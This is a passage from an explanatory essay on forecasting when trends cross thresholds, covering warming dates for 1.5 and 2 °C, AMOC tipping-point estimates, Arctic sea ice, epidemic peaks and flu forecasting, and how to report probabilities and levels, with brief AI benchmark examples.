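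Those data come from *The kinematics of global warming* (Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés, 2026), which fits four kinds of trend to five major temperature records. The quadratic trend assumes that the warming rate has changed steadily since 1970. The changepoint trend joins two straight lines at a break. The other two trends are more flexible: the state-space trend lets the acceleration drift over time, and the local trend relies mainly on nearby years.

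All four give current warming of around 1.42 °C, with averages across the records ranging from 1.38 to 1.46 °C. Their estimates of the current rate of warming differ much more. The table shows the trends fitted to the average of the five records, extended from July 2026.

| Trend and assumption about the future | Current rate, °C per decade | Reaches 1.5 °C | Reaches 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, same acceleration | 0.28 | Late 2030 | Late 2046 |
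| Changepoint, same rate | 0.35 | Late 2028 | Late 2042 |
| State-space, same rate | 0.44 | Mid-2028 | Late 2039 |
| State-space, same acceleration | 0.44 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2037 |
| Local, same rate | 0.50 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2037 |
| Local, same acceleration | 0.50 | Mid-2027 | Late 2035 |

The 1.5 °C dates differ by 3.4 years, mostly because the trends start from different levels. If they all started from the state-space level, the difference would shrink to about 1.4 years. A common starting level barely changes the range of 2 °C dates, which still run from about 2036 to 2046. As with the index in the earlier sections, the slope matters more than the starting level once the crossing date is far enough away.

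Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés call these dates "conditional illustrations, not forecasts". They calculate the dates by assuming that the current rate or acceleration continues, and they leave out the uncertainty in estimating that rate or acceleration. The 90% interval for the state-space rate is 0.35 to 0.61 °C per decade. Using the two ends of that interval turns the single date of late 2039 into a range from early 2036 to 2043, without accounting for any change in emissions.

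The choice between the trends depends on whether the recent acceleration will last. In the state-space model, the average rate across the five records rose from 0.28 °C per decade in mid-2016 to 0.45 in mid-2026. If the rate rose steadily, warming was about 1.06 °C in mid-2016. A forecaster who extended the 2016 rate would have expected warming to reach 1.5 °C in 2032 and 2 °C in about 2050. At the faster rate, the first date is about four years earlier and the second is 10 to 13 years earlier.

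Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés prefer the state-space model, which had the smallest error in 16 of 20 comparisons on simulated data. In one test, the true warming path was a smoothed version of NASA's record. The quadratic trend's nominal 90% intervals for the current warming rate never contained the true value, because they allowed for scatter around a quadratic but not for a different shape of curve. This test favoured flexible methods, since the true path wasn't quadratic. But even in simulations where the true path was quadratic, the intervals contained the true rate only 79% of the time.

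Forecasters still have reasons not to extend the fastest rates to 2 °C. Some of the recent speed-up could be natural variability included in the model's trend. The model adjusts for El Niño, volcanoes and the solar cycle, but Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés didn't test whether the observed record understates natural variability. The rate at the end of a record is also harder to estimate than an average over a decade, because there are no later data to check it against. A straight line fitted to the state-space trend for 2016–2025 rises by only 0.35 °C per decade. A forecast for 2 °C needs the average rate over the next ten to twenty years, which no method can determine from past data.

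### The baseline and the official estimates

The close agreement on 1.42 °C does not reflect one large uncertainty. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés shifted all five records so that 1991–2020 averages 0.88 °C above pre-industrial levels, the same offset that the Copernicus tool uses. If the true offset is 0.1 °C higher or lower, every record is off by that 0.1 °C, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

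An error of that size moves the date by almost four years at the Copernicus tool's warming rate, but by only 2.2 years at 0.45 °C per decade. With the lowest offset in the Copernicus calculation, 0.80 °C, current warming would be 1.34 °C and would reach 1.5 °C in early 2030 at the faster rate. With the highest offset, 0.94 °C, current warming would be 1.48 °C and would reach 1.5 °C around the start of 2027 at the same rate.

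Official estimates fall in the same period or slightly later. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the 20-year crossing in the early 2030s. The Copernicus tool gave late 2029 from data up to January 2025. In two newer assessments that Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés also cite, Thorne and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.34 °C at the end of 2024, and Forster and colleagues estimate that it is rising by 0.27 °C per decade. Together these figures give a crossing in late 2030.

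However, the first figure has a wide 90% range, which Thorne and colleagues give as 1.18 to 1.50 °C. At 0.27 °C per decade, the lower end puts the crossing in late 2036, and the upper end means it had already happened by the end of 2024. Measuring the level of warming better would therefore narrow the range of dates for crossing 1.5 °C more than another decade spent estimating its rate.

### Dating a tipping point

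The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. Fresh water from rain and melting ice can weaken it. In many models it collapses when the flow of fresh water passes a critical level, called a tipping point. Nobody has observed a collapse in modern times, so forecasters don't know what that level is. Some try to estimate the date of a collapse from signs that the circulation is becoming less stable.

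Imagine a ball in a bowl that random pushes keep moving. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. It wanders further from the centre, so its variance rises, and its position at one moment is closer to its position the moment before, so its autocorrelation rises. Scientists call this critical slowing down. To turn it into a date, they take four steps:

1. Estimate the recovery rate α from the fluctuations. If σ is the strength of the pushes, the variance is σ² ÷ 2α.
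2. Assume a saddle-node bifurcation, the simplest kind of tipping point, where a stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear. Near such a point, α² is proportional to the distance left.
3. Assume that outside conditions close that distance at a constant rate, so that α² falls in a straight line.
4. Extend the line to α² = 0.

The time left is today's α² divided by the amount it falls each year, which is again a gap divided by a slope. But here the forecaster must infer the gap from the size of the fluctuations. If the variance doubles while the random disturbances stay equally strong, α halves and α² falls to a quarter, so the system has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold. A 10% error in the variance changes the estimate of the remaining distance by roughly 20%.

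Continuous measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in, or fingerprint, in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. They took the temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic, which the AMOC helps to warm, and subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming. They estimated that the approach to the tipping point began in 1924.

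Extending α² in a straight line gave a tipping date of 2057 for the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), while fitting the whole model to the data at once gave 2065. A parametric bootstrap with 1,000 simulated records gave a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109. Random fluctuations could also cause the AMOC to collapse before it reaches the tipping point.

The Ditlevsens wrote that their result assumes the model is approximately correct and that the uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work. They subtracted the global change twice because that best matched another reconstruction of the AMOC for 1957–2004. When they subtracted it only once as a check, the date moved to 2123, outside the original interval, and the new interval was 2075 to 2288.

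### What happens when the assumptions change

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested the Ditlevsens' second method on simulated systems and then on other data. The method outperformed two other ways of extrapolating a date when a simulated system met all of the method's assumptions. But it also gave a date in every one of 10,000 simulations of a system that has no tipping point, because it assumes that tipping will happen and only estimates when.

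A good fit to the data does little to rule out this kind of error. The Ditlevsens supported their model by showing that its errors followed the expected distribution. Ben-Yami and colleagues tested that model on data generated from a slightly more realistic AMOC model with two variables. It fitted these data about as well as it had fitted the real record, but its predicted dates were too early on average.

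They then applied the same method to several sets of real data. With the Ditlevsens' fingerprint, three temperature datasets gave tipping dates from the 2000s to the 3000s, and other fingerprints extended the range beyond the year 4700. One of the datasets comes in 200 versions that represent its measurement uncertainty. These versions gave ranges thousands of years wide, and for some fingerprints almost a quarter of them never reached a tipping point.

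Gaps in old ocean records are one reason threshold-crossing dates are fragile. The dataset the Ditlevsens used fills these gaps with values close to the average, which makes early temperatures look too steady. The variance later rose partly because ships and satellites measured more of the ocean. Of the datasets Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only this one showed variance rising over the whole period. A method that uses rising variance as a sign of approaching collapse will therefore produce a warning when measurement improves.

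The assumption of a steady approach to the threshold is also doubtful. The logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration has risen roughly linearly since 1850, but Ben-Yami and colleagues found that this would continue only in an extreme scenario of rapid growth in fossil fuel use. If emissions policy slows the rise, a forecast based on the same historical record gives a later crossing date or none.

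Ben-Yami and colleagues still find significant slowing down in several AMOC fingerprints after allowing for errors in the data. When they carry the same errors through to a tipping date, the range runs from 2050 to infinity. The evidence therefore supports a loss of stability much better than it supports any particular tipping date. The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf similarly thought the Ditlevsens' paper added to the evidence that the tipping point is closer than scientists had believed, but that its location remained very uncertain.

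Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues again challenge the Ditlevsens' method in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse* (2026). *Predicting tipping points* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the collapses in climate simulations are true switches between two stable states or temporary responses. If they are temporary, a tipping date has no settled meaning.

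### Does a shorter forecast work better?

Instead of predicting a date, a forecaster could predict whether the system will tip within a set period, such as the next ten years. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated systems. They extrapolated α² over a fixed period and predicted tipping if it fell below a chosen cut-off. They measured how well this prediction separated the systems that tipped from those that didn't.

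The predictions were good when the system was already close to tipping and the period was short. They got worse quickly with longer periods or earlier forecasts, even though these systems suited the method. When the outside pressure rose and then fell, the method could predict tipping that never happened.

Warnings did worst for pairs of systems in which a slow one drives a faster one. When the fast system tipped while the slow one was still tipping, warnings given before the slow system started to tip were no better than guesses. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that Greenland's ice and the AMOC might be such a pair, because meltwater flow is greatest while the ice sheet is collapsing. A reliable warning might then arrive too late for anyone to prepare.

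Longer records would help, but they would take decades or centuries to collect. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years' warning of a collapse in one climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. In another model, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the usual statistical signals depended on which years they analysed. They instead proposed monitoring the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. That indicator suggests the AMOC is heading towards tipping, but it doesn't give a year. According to the review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations*, just detecting a decline in the direct measurements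 may take 29 to 67 years of data, which means waiting until some time between 2033 and 2071, counting from 2004.

Climate models mostly project a later collapse, if any. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* notes that none of the models in the IPCC's latest assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the IPCC had become less confident in that finding. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, commenting on a study of 34 models under extreme conditions, said the AMOC weakened in all of them but collapsed in none. The Ditlevsens object that such models may be too stable, partly because their makers tune them to the historical climate. The model results therefore cast doubt on a mid-century date but can't rule one out.

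### Ice-free Arctic summers

Scientists agree on the threshold for an ice-free Arctic, 1 million square kilometres of sea ice, and satellites have measured the ice since the late 1970s. Even so, in Jahn and colleagues' simulations, the date of the first ice-free summer varied by about two decades because of natural variability alone. The choice between high and moderate emissions added at least five years of uncertainty, and the dates from different climate models spanned more than a century.

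Some early forecasts were far more precise. In *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (2012), Wieslaw Maslowski and colleagues used the volume of ice left in 2007 and the rate of loss since 1996 to estimate that summer ice would nearly disappear by 2016, give or take three years. They called the estimate highly uncertain and treated it as a lower bound on the date. In September 2019, at the end of that range, the Arctic still had about 4 million square kilometres of ice, four times the threshold.

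Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that September Arctic sea ice area had shown no statistically significant decline since 2005. They found similar pauses in many climate simulations, even with high emissions, and thought this one could last another five to ten years. A forecaster who used only the data since 2005 would estimate a slope indistinguishable from zero, and Fieller's method would give the crossing date no upper limit. That would be as misleading as the 2016 date, because greenhouse gases were still warming the Arctic during the pause. Natural variability had hidden their effect on the ice, just as it had probably exaggerated it in the years before.

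### Slope, model and variability

More data would help these three forecasts to different degrees. The 2 °C date is uncertain mainly because the slope of the trend is uncertain. At the rates in the table, the quadratic and state-space trends diverge by about 0.16 °C in ten years, which is more than the typical uncertainty in today's trend level, excluding baseline uncertainty. Another decade of measurements should therefore rule out some of the dates, though a change in emissions could make new ones plausible.

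For the AMOC, the largest uncertainty comes from the choice of model and data. Narrowing the interval around 2065 wouldn't help if the AMOC has no tipping point of the assumed kind. For the Arctic, the date of the first ice-free summer would remain uncertain by about two decades even if scientists had a perfect model and knew future emissions. The failed 2016 forecast also assumed too steep a rate of ice loss, which natural variability had helped to produce.

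Some climate dates have held up. In *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (1981), James Hansen and colleagues predicted that warming from carbon dioxide would emerge from natural variability by the end of the century. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Hansen's team had calculated the warming from physics instead of extending the recent trend, which would have misled them because global temperatures had risen little between the 1940s and the 1970s. The warming they expected was also well above their threshold, and they gave a deadline two decades away instead of a particular year.

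## Epidemic peaks and capacity limits

Early in an epidemic, the number of patients can rise so steeply that the date when hospitals run out of beds is fairly certain. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 beds for patients with a new disease, 125 of them are occupied, and the number of patients doubles every three days. The beds fill after three doublings, or nine days. If the hospital doubles its beds to 2,000, they fill only three days later, after one more doubling.

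If the doubling time could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5 days, the original 1,000 beds fill between day 7.5 and day 10.5. The number of people who need a bed is much less certain, ranging from about 740 to 1,500 on day 9 and from about 2,400 to 8,000 on day 15.

In March 2020, Medical Xpress (2020) reported that some regions of England could run out of intensive-care beds within two weeks, according to a Cambridge model. The model assumed that COVID-19 cases would grow exponentially, as they had in Italy.

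A forecast of when hospitals will overflow assumes a constant growth rate, but a change in growth shortly before that date may not affect it, because patients need hospital care some time after infection. *Predicting hospital capacity* (2020) describes an imaginary city with 5,000 beds, where new infections double every five days. A fifth of infected people need hospital care, and they arrive ten days after infection and stay for 12 days. If there are 1,000 new infections on day 1 and infections were already growing at this rate, the beds run out on day 21. On day 11 the hospitals are only a quarter full, but everyone who will fill them is already infected, so even a perfect lockdown that day would come too late to prevent the overflow.

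Hospital numbers reflect the infections of ten days ago. A forecaster who knows that infections have grown steadily up to today can therefore trust an overflow date up to about ten days ahead, but hospital numbers alone don't show the most recent infections. Later dates also depend on what people and governments do next.

### Why the peak is harder to date

The simplest standard model of an epidemic, the SIR model, divides the population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. Infected people meet others at some rate, but only susceptible ones can catch the disease, so

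growth rate of infections = β × susceptible share − γ,

where β is the rate at which an infected person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery. Infections peak when the growth rate reaches zero. Without a change in behaviour, it falls only as fast as the epidemic uses up susceptible people.

Suppose each infected person would infect 1.3 others in a fully susceptible population and stays infectious for four days on average. Early on, infections grow by about 7.5% a day, and a 5% error in the case count moves the predicted date of reaching a fixed level by about 16 hours. Near the peak, the growth rate falls by only 0.24 percentage points a day, so an error of one percentage point in the growth rate moves the predicted peak date by more than four days. Infections also stay within 5% of their maximum for about 13 days, so it can take time to see that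 the peak has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* analysed the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect the turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened.

### Spain in March 2020

Lockdowns make the date of the peak even harder to predict, because they may or may not push growth below zero long before susceptible people run out. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could have predicted the date of Spain's first COVID-19 peak while cases were still rising.

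Their model adds a group of people in confinement to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*, either for essential work or because they break the rules. In the long run, a share *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*) of them remains outside confinement. If that share is small enough, each case leads to fewer than one new case and the epidemic peaks. Otherwise, the lockdown only slows the epidemic, and cases keep growing exponentially at a lower rate until too few people are left to infect. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown doesn't show that a peak is coming.

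Spain's official records began on 28 February and its schools closed on 11 March, which left only 12 days of unrestrained growth in the data. Castro and colleagues used Bayesian methods to fit the model to data up to 29 March, treating the school closure as the start of confinement. They found a posterior probability of only 26% that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak. The 95% interval for future cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth.

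In the model, the time from the start of confinement to the peak is

ln(β*q* ÷ (λ(*p* + *q*) − β*p*)) ÷ (*p* + *q*),

where λ is the combined rate of recovery and death. At the border between controlling the epidemic and merely slowing it, λ(*p* + *q*) − β*p* is zero and the peak date is infinitely far away. The table keeps β, *q* and λ at the medians of Castro and colleagues' fit and varies only the share of confined people who leave each day.

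| Share leaving confinement each day | Active cases on 29 March, first row = 100 | Days from confinement to peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 62 |
| 0.3% | 101.5 | 87 |
| 0.4% | 103 | never |

On 29 March these three epidemics differ by at most 3%, which noise in the official counts could easily hide. One peaks in May, one peaks in June, and the lockdown doesn't control the third.

Better data would help only partly. When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to simulated data with no noise, the possible paths still spread out quickly, and adding more days of data didn't always narrow them. Even with data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, predictions of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

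Spain's active cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove that 26% was too low, because that figure was calculated on the assumption that the first lockdown would continue unchanged. On 30 March Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, which Castro and colleagues think may have helped to reverse the epidemic's growth. The 26% also depends on the priors, and less realistic priors gave less consistent predictions. Other evidence might have narrowed the range. For example, mobile phone data can show how many people are leaving home, but can't be used to predict new government restrictions.

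### The record of published peak dates

Some of the best-known peak dates of 2020 came from a tool that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington built to help American hospitals plan. An early version, described by Nautilus (2020), put the US peak on 15 April, with a shortage of 61,509 hospital beds. Popular Science's *See when COVID-19 could hit your state hardest* used a later version, with data released on 7 April, in which the peak had moved four days earlier, to about 11 April, while the shortage had fallen by about three quarters, to 15,852 beds.

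The date was steadier partly because of how IHME calculated it. The early model fitted deaths to a bell-shaped curve, which always has a peak. Castro and colleagues criticise simple growth curves because such curves can't represent an epidemic that a lockdown slows but doesn't stop, or one that stays on a plateau for months. A bell-shaped curve also falls as fast as it rises, but US deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. The early model projected 81,114 deaths by August, and the country passed that total in mid-May. Several states had begun relaxing their rules in late April, too recently to explain much of the error.

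Flu forecasts provide a longer record, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a forecasting challenge, now called FluSight, nearly every winter since 2013. Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues (2016), in *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention's predict the 2013–2014*, evaluated 13 sets of forecasts from the first season. The challenge measured flu activity as the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which peaked at 4.6% in the last full week of December.

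| Date of forecast | Peak week correct to within a week | Peak height correct to within 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | 8% | 23% |
| 19 December | 15% | 46% |
| 2 January | 15% | 38% |
| 16 January | 46% | 77% |
| 30 January | 85% | 85% |

In early December, the median forecast put the peak five weeks too late. Most forecasts did not have the right week until the end of January, a month after the peak. The forecasts of peak height look more accurate, but the margin was generous, since any forecast from 3.6% to 5.6% counted as correct.

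In later seasons, teams had to give probabilities. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, scored 14 models on a scale where 1 is perfect and higher scores mean the model gave more probability to what actually happened. The median score was 0.66 for the level of illness one week ahead and 0.29 for four weeks ahead. It was 0.30 for the height of the peak and 0.03 for the week it occurred. The scores for weeks and levels aren't directly comparable because weeks and levels are measured on different scales. It is fairer to compare the peak-week scores with that of a forecast based only on the average of past seasons, which scored 0.05. Six of the 14 models beat it.

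The peak came in early March that season, later than usual. McGowan and colleagues found that forecasts of the peak week were worse in places with later peaks. Four weeks before the peak, no model assigned the correct week a probability above 50%, and in the peak week itself, only 36% of the models did.

The height of a peak isn't always easier to forecast than its date. The 2017–18 flu season was one of the most severe in 15 years. In *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) report that four to six weeks before the peak, their combined forecast gave its actual height a probability of only 5 or 6% on average.

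Elsewhere, some forecasts of peak dates have been quite accurate. In *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, the best method for Hong Kong predicted the peak week to within a week 57% of the time from four weeks away, and 78% from one week away. *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model* (2026) tested a model on past winters at four hospitals in Santiago, Chile. The model predicted the peak's date better than its height, often more than a month ahead.

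The Santiago model combines SIR equations with data from earlier winters. If an illness returns at about the same time each year, those data give a good estimate of the peak date before this year's cases provide much evidence. A new virus has no such data, and an unusual season can peak at a different time.

### Whether the flu challenge kept the peak

FluSight still accepts forecasts of the peak week but no longer gives them much priority. After the pandemic began, the challenge switched from forecasting flu-like illness to forecasting hospital admissions with confirmed flu, partly because COVID-19 causes similar symptoms, which made flu-like illness a poorer measure of flu. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) covers forecasts of weekly admissions one to four weeks ahead.

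CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, the rules for last winter's challenge, lists five targets in order of priority: weekly admissions, flu's share of emergency visits, the direction in which admissions are moving, the peak week, and the peak height. CDC includes the two peak targets because they are intuitive, can help health officials act, and describe the season as a whole.

Last winter also showed that "the peak" can be ambiguous. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, gave the week of 4 January as the most likely peak for flu, COVID-19 and RSV (a common respiratory virus) in its *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025). Flu admissions were highest in the week ending 27 December, close to that forecast. But IZ Summit Partners' *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026) reported two waves, with type A flu peaking in late December and type B in March. A hospital that assumed the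 danger ended in December would have been unprepared for the second wave.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that hospitals will overflow can lead people to stay at home, which may prevent the overflow, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that forecasters should therefore make conditional predictions, which state what will happen under each possible response.

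A reader of the essay replied that a forecaster can often allow for people's reaction to the forecast. Suppose the chance of overflow would be 90% if the forecaster announced no risk, and falls by 0.8 percentage points for every point of risk announced. Announcing 90% would reduce the chance to 18%, so that forecast would be wrong. Announcing 50% would reduce it to 50%, which matches the forecast. Mathematicians call this matching value a fixed point, and there is always one if the chance of overflow varies smoothly with the announced probability.

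However, policy doesn't always respond smoothly. Suppose hospitals will overflow in 20 days without a lockdown and never with one, and the government will order a lockdown if the forecast date is less than 30 days away. If the forecaster announces 20 days, the government orders a lockdown and the hospitals never overflow. If the forecaster announces 40 days, or "never", the government doesn't order one and the hospitals overflow in 20 days. No single date can be right in this case, but the conditional forecast "in 20 days without a lockdown, never with one" is right whatever the government does.

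Officials deciding whether to act need to know the chance of overflow with and without action. Even where a fixed point exists, it may not be the number they need. In the first example, an accurate forecast of 50% already includes the public's reaction to the forecast.

### Testing scenario projections

Scenario projections apply this idea by stating the assumptions behind each possible path. IHME's April 2020 version assumed that every state would adopt the strictest distancing rules within a week and keep them until at least the end of May. Scenarios can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. The Flu Scenario Modeling Hub has combined different assumptions about how well the vaccine works and how much immunity people already have.

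Before testing a scenario projection, a forecaster has to check which of its assumptions held. If the government ended the lockdown early, a high death toll is weak evidence against a projection that assumed the lockdown would continue. But modellers can use a wrong assumption to excuse any failure, because some assumption is nearly always a little wrong. They should say beforehand how closely reality has to match a scenario for the test to count.

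CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compared the agency's outlook with what happened, although CDC said the outlook offered scenarios and was not a prediction or a forecast. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* did the same for the next season. In August 2025, CDC modellers had projected the winter COVID-19 wave with and without a new variant that could partly evade immunity. The median peak date was 10 January 2026 in both scenarios.

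Hospital admissions for COVID-19 peaked in the week ending 3 January, so the projected date was about right, but the projected peak was too high. No new variant of that kind had become common, so a different scenario coming true doesn't explain the error. CDC suggests that a large summer wave had left more people immune, that infections had become milder, or that hospitals were testing and reporting less.

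CDC's experts had made separate forecasts based on the previous winter. They expected the COVID-19 peak to be about as high as the previous winter's 4.2 weekly admissions per 100,000 people or higher, but it reached only 2.0. They also correctly expected the combined peak for COVID-19, flu and RSV to be within 20% of the previous winter's, and it was 15% lower. The combined forecast was the more useful one for a hospital that uses the same beds for all three diseases. Past timing had worked well for COVID-19 that winter, but RSV peaked in late February, although it had typically peaked in December or January in earlier seasons.

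### What health agencies publish now

CDC's weekly flu forecast gives a range of hospital admissions for the next few weeks but no peak date. *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), issued in mid-November, combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups. The combined forecast was 8,300 to 34,400 admissions in the week ending 28 November, so the top of the range was about four times the bottom less than three weeks ahead. In Europe, the RespiCast project has published forecasts one to four weeks ahead for 26 countries since 2023, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025).

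Short-range forecasts don't predict the peak itself, but they are still less reliable near it. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the forecast intervals contained the actual number of admissions least often on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked. The combined forecast's 50% interval also missed the rise in November and the fall in January. During last winter's surge, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) warned that the forecasts had recently become less accurate and should be interpreted with more caution.

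CDC's outlook for a whole winter now focuses on the height of the peak. CDC expects about as many hospitalizations at the peak of the 2026–27 season as at the previous season's peak (*Respiratory Illnesses Data Channel*, 2026). In March 2026, when the 2025–26 peak had apparently passed, CDC placed the highest combined peak "to date" in the week ending 3 January but said that further increases were possible (*2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook*, 2026).

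CDC also estimates the probability that infections are growing now. It uses emergency department visits to estimate the reproduction number, *R*t, which is the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. Infections grow when *R*t is above 1 and decline when it is below 1, so a peak is the moment when it falls through 1. Instead of dating that moment, CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* reports the probability that *R*t is above 1, in five categories:

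| Probability that infections are growing | Category |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | Growing |
| 75–90% | Likely growing |
| 25–75% | Not changing |
| 10–25% | Likely declining |
| Below 10% | Declining |

The middle label, "not changing", can mislead because it covers both places where infections are steady and places where the data can't show whether they are rising or falling. Suppose the best estimate of *R*t is 1.1 and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution. If the standard error is 0.05, the chance of growth is 98% and the category is "growing", but if it is 0.2, the chance is 69% and the category is "not changing". The probability of growth is therefore more informative than the category.

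The estimate also depends on how long people typically take to infect others, and it can be wrong if the share of infected people who go to an emergency department suddenly changes. It shows only whether infections are growing or shrinking, so CDC advises reading it alongside measures of how much illness there is. A hospital with few patients may have time to prepare even if infections are growing, while a full one can still be in trouble after infections start to fall.

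## Reporting probabilities, levels and growth rates

CDC's weekly flu pages give a range of future admissions and the chance that infections are growing, but no peak date. A forecaster can report the index from the earlier sections in the same way. It is 40 points below its threshold and rises 4 points a year, with a standard error for that slope of 1 point a year in the steady case and 2 in the noisy one.

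| | Steady case | Noisy case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having crossed by year 5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Chance of having crossed by year 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of having crossed by year 20 | 97.5% | 84% |
| Chance that the slope is zero or negative | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Expected level in year 5 | 20 ± 6 points below the threshold | 20 ± 11 points below |
| Expected level in year 10 | at the threshold, ± 11 points | at the threshold, ± 20 points |
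| Expected level in year 20 | 40 ± 20 points above | 40 ± 40 points above |

The ± figures are one standard error. Both cases have a central date of 10 years, so someone who heard only the date would think the two forecasts equally good. Every row except the second shows the extra uncertainty in the noisy case.

### Probabilities by a date

These probabilities come from the same curve as the dates, and a full distribution of dates contains the same information if it includes the chance of never crossing. Probabilities are more useful when a forecaster has room for only one or two numbers, because a probability always lies between 0 and 100%, while a central estimate of the date can be infinite.

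Suppose new data lower the estimated slope in the noisy case and leave its standard error at 2 points a year.

| Estimated slope, points a year | Central date | Chance of having crossed by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 years | 84% |
| 2 | 20 years | 50% |
| 1 | 40 years | 31% |
| 0.1 | 400 years | 17% |
| 0 | none | 16% |

The data hardly distinguish a slope of 0.1 from a slope of zero, so it is reasonable that the probability changes by only about one percentage point between the last two rows. But the crossing date goes from 400 years away to no date at all.

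Probabilities can still swing widely if the chosen year falls where the curve is steep. In the steady case, moving the slope by one standard error has this effect:

| Estimated slope, points a year | Central date | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 years | under 0.01% | 18% | 84% |
| 4 | 10 years | 0.1% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 8 years | 1% | 82% | 99.8% |

The chance of crossing by year 10 is fragile, ranging from 18% to 82%. It changes even more when the forecast is more precise. If both standard errors in the steady case were a fifth as large, adding 2 points to the gap would delay the central date by only six months but cut the chance of crossing by year 10 from 50% to 18%. In the noisy case, the same revision would cut it only to 46%.

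A small change in the forecast can cause a large change in the probability of crossing by a given year. Reporting the probability for several years helps readers see this, because the probabilities for years well before and well after the central date change much less. Someone with a fixed deadline in year 10 still needs the probability for that year, even if it is volatile, because a six-month delay can decide whether the crossing comes before the deadline.

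### Levels at fixed dates

The error in a forecast level grows steadily with time but stays finite. Raising the slope's standard error from 2 to 2.1 leaves Fieller's interval for the date with no upper limit, but it raises the standard error of the level in year 10 only from 20.4 to 21.4 points.

A level forecast also doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. If two users of the index disagree about its threshold by 8 points, their crossing dates differ by two years, but they can use the same level forecast.

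Levels are a poor choice for reporting fast exponential growth. If every 4 points of the index represent one doubling, an error of 10.8 points in year 10 corresponds to a factor of 6.5 in either direction. In the noisy case, the error is 20.4 points, which corresponds to a factor of 34. Forecasters should state such levels in doublings or forecast only a few doublings ahead.

Scores with a maximum have a different problem. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says part of the mistake was treating equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Near 100%, the score barely moves even if the systems improve a lot, so a forecaster has to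 switch to a harder test.

### Growth rates and doubling times

In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, the doubling time moved by less than 10% and the horizons by as much as a factor of 2.3. Logarithms explain the difference. If every horizon *H* is too high by the same factor *k*, then

log₂(*kH*) = log₂ *k* + log₂ *H*,

so the whole trend line moves up by log₂ *k* and its slope stays the same.

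This protection fails when the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks take a typical person an hour, but its 16-hour tasks would take that person 32 hours, because METR gave them to stronger people. A measured rise from 1 to 16 hours is four doublings, but the true rise is from 1 to 32 hours, which is five, so the true doubling time is a fifth shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias.

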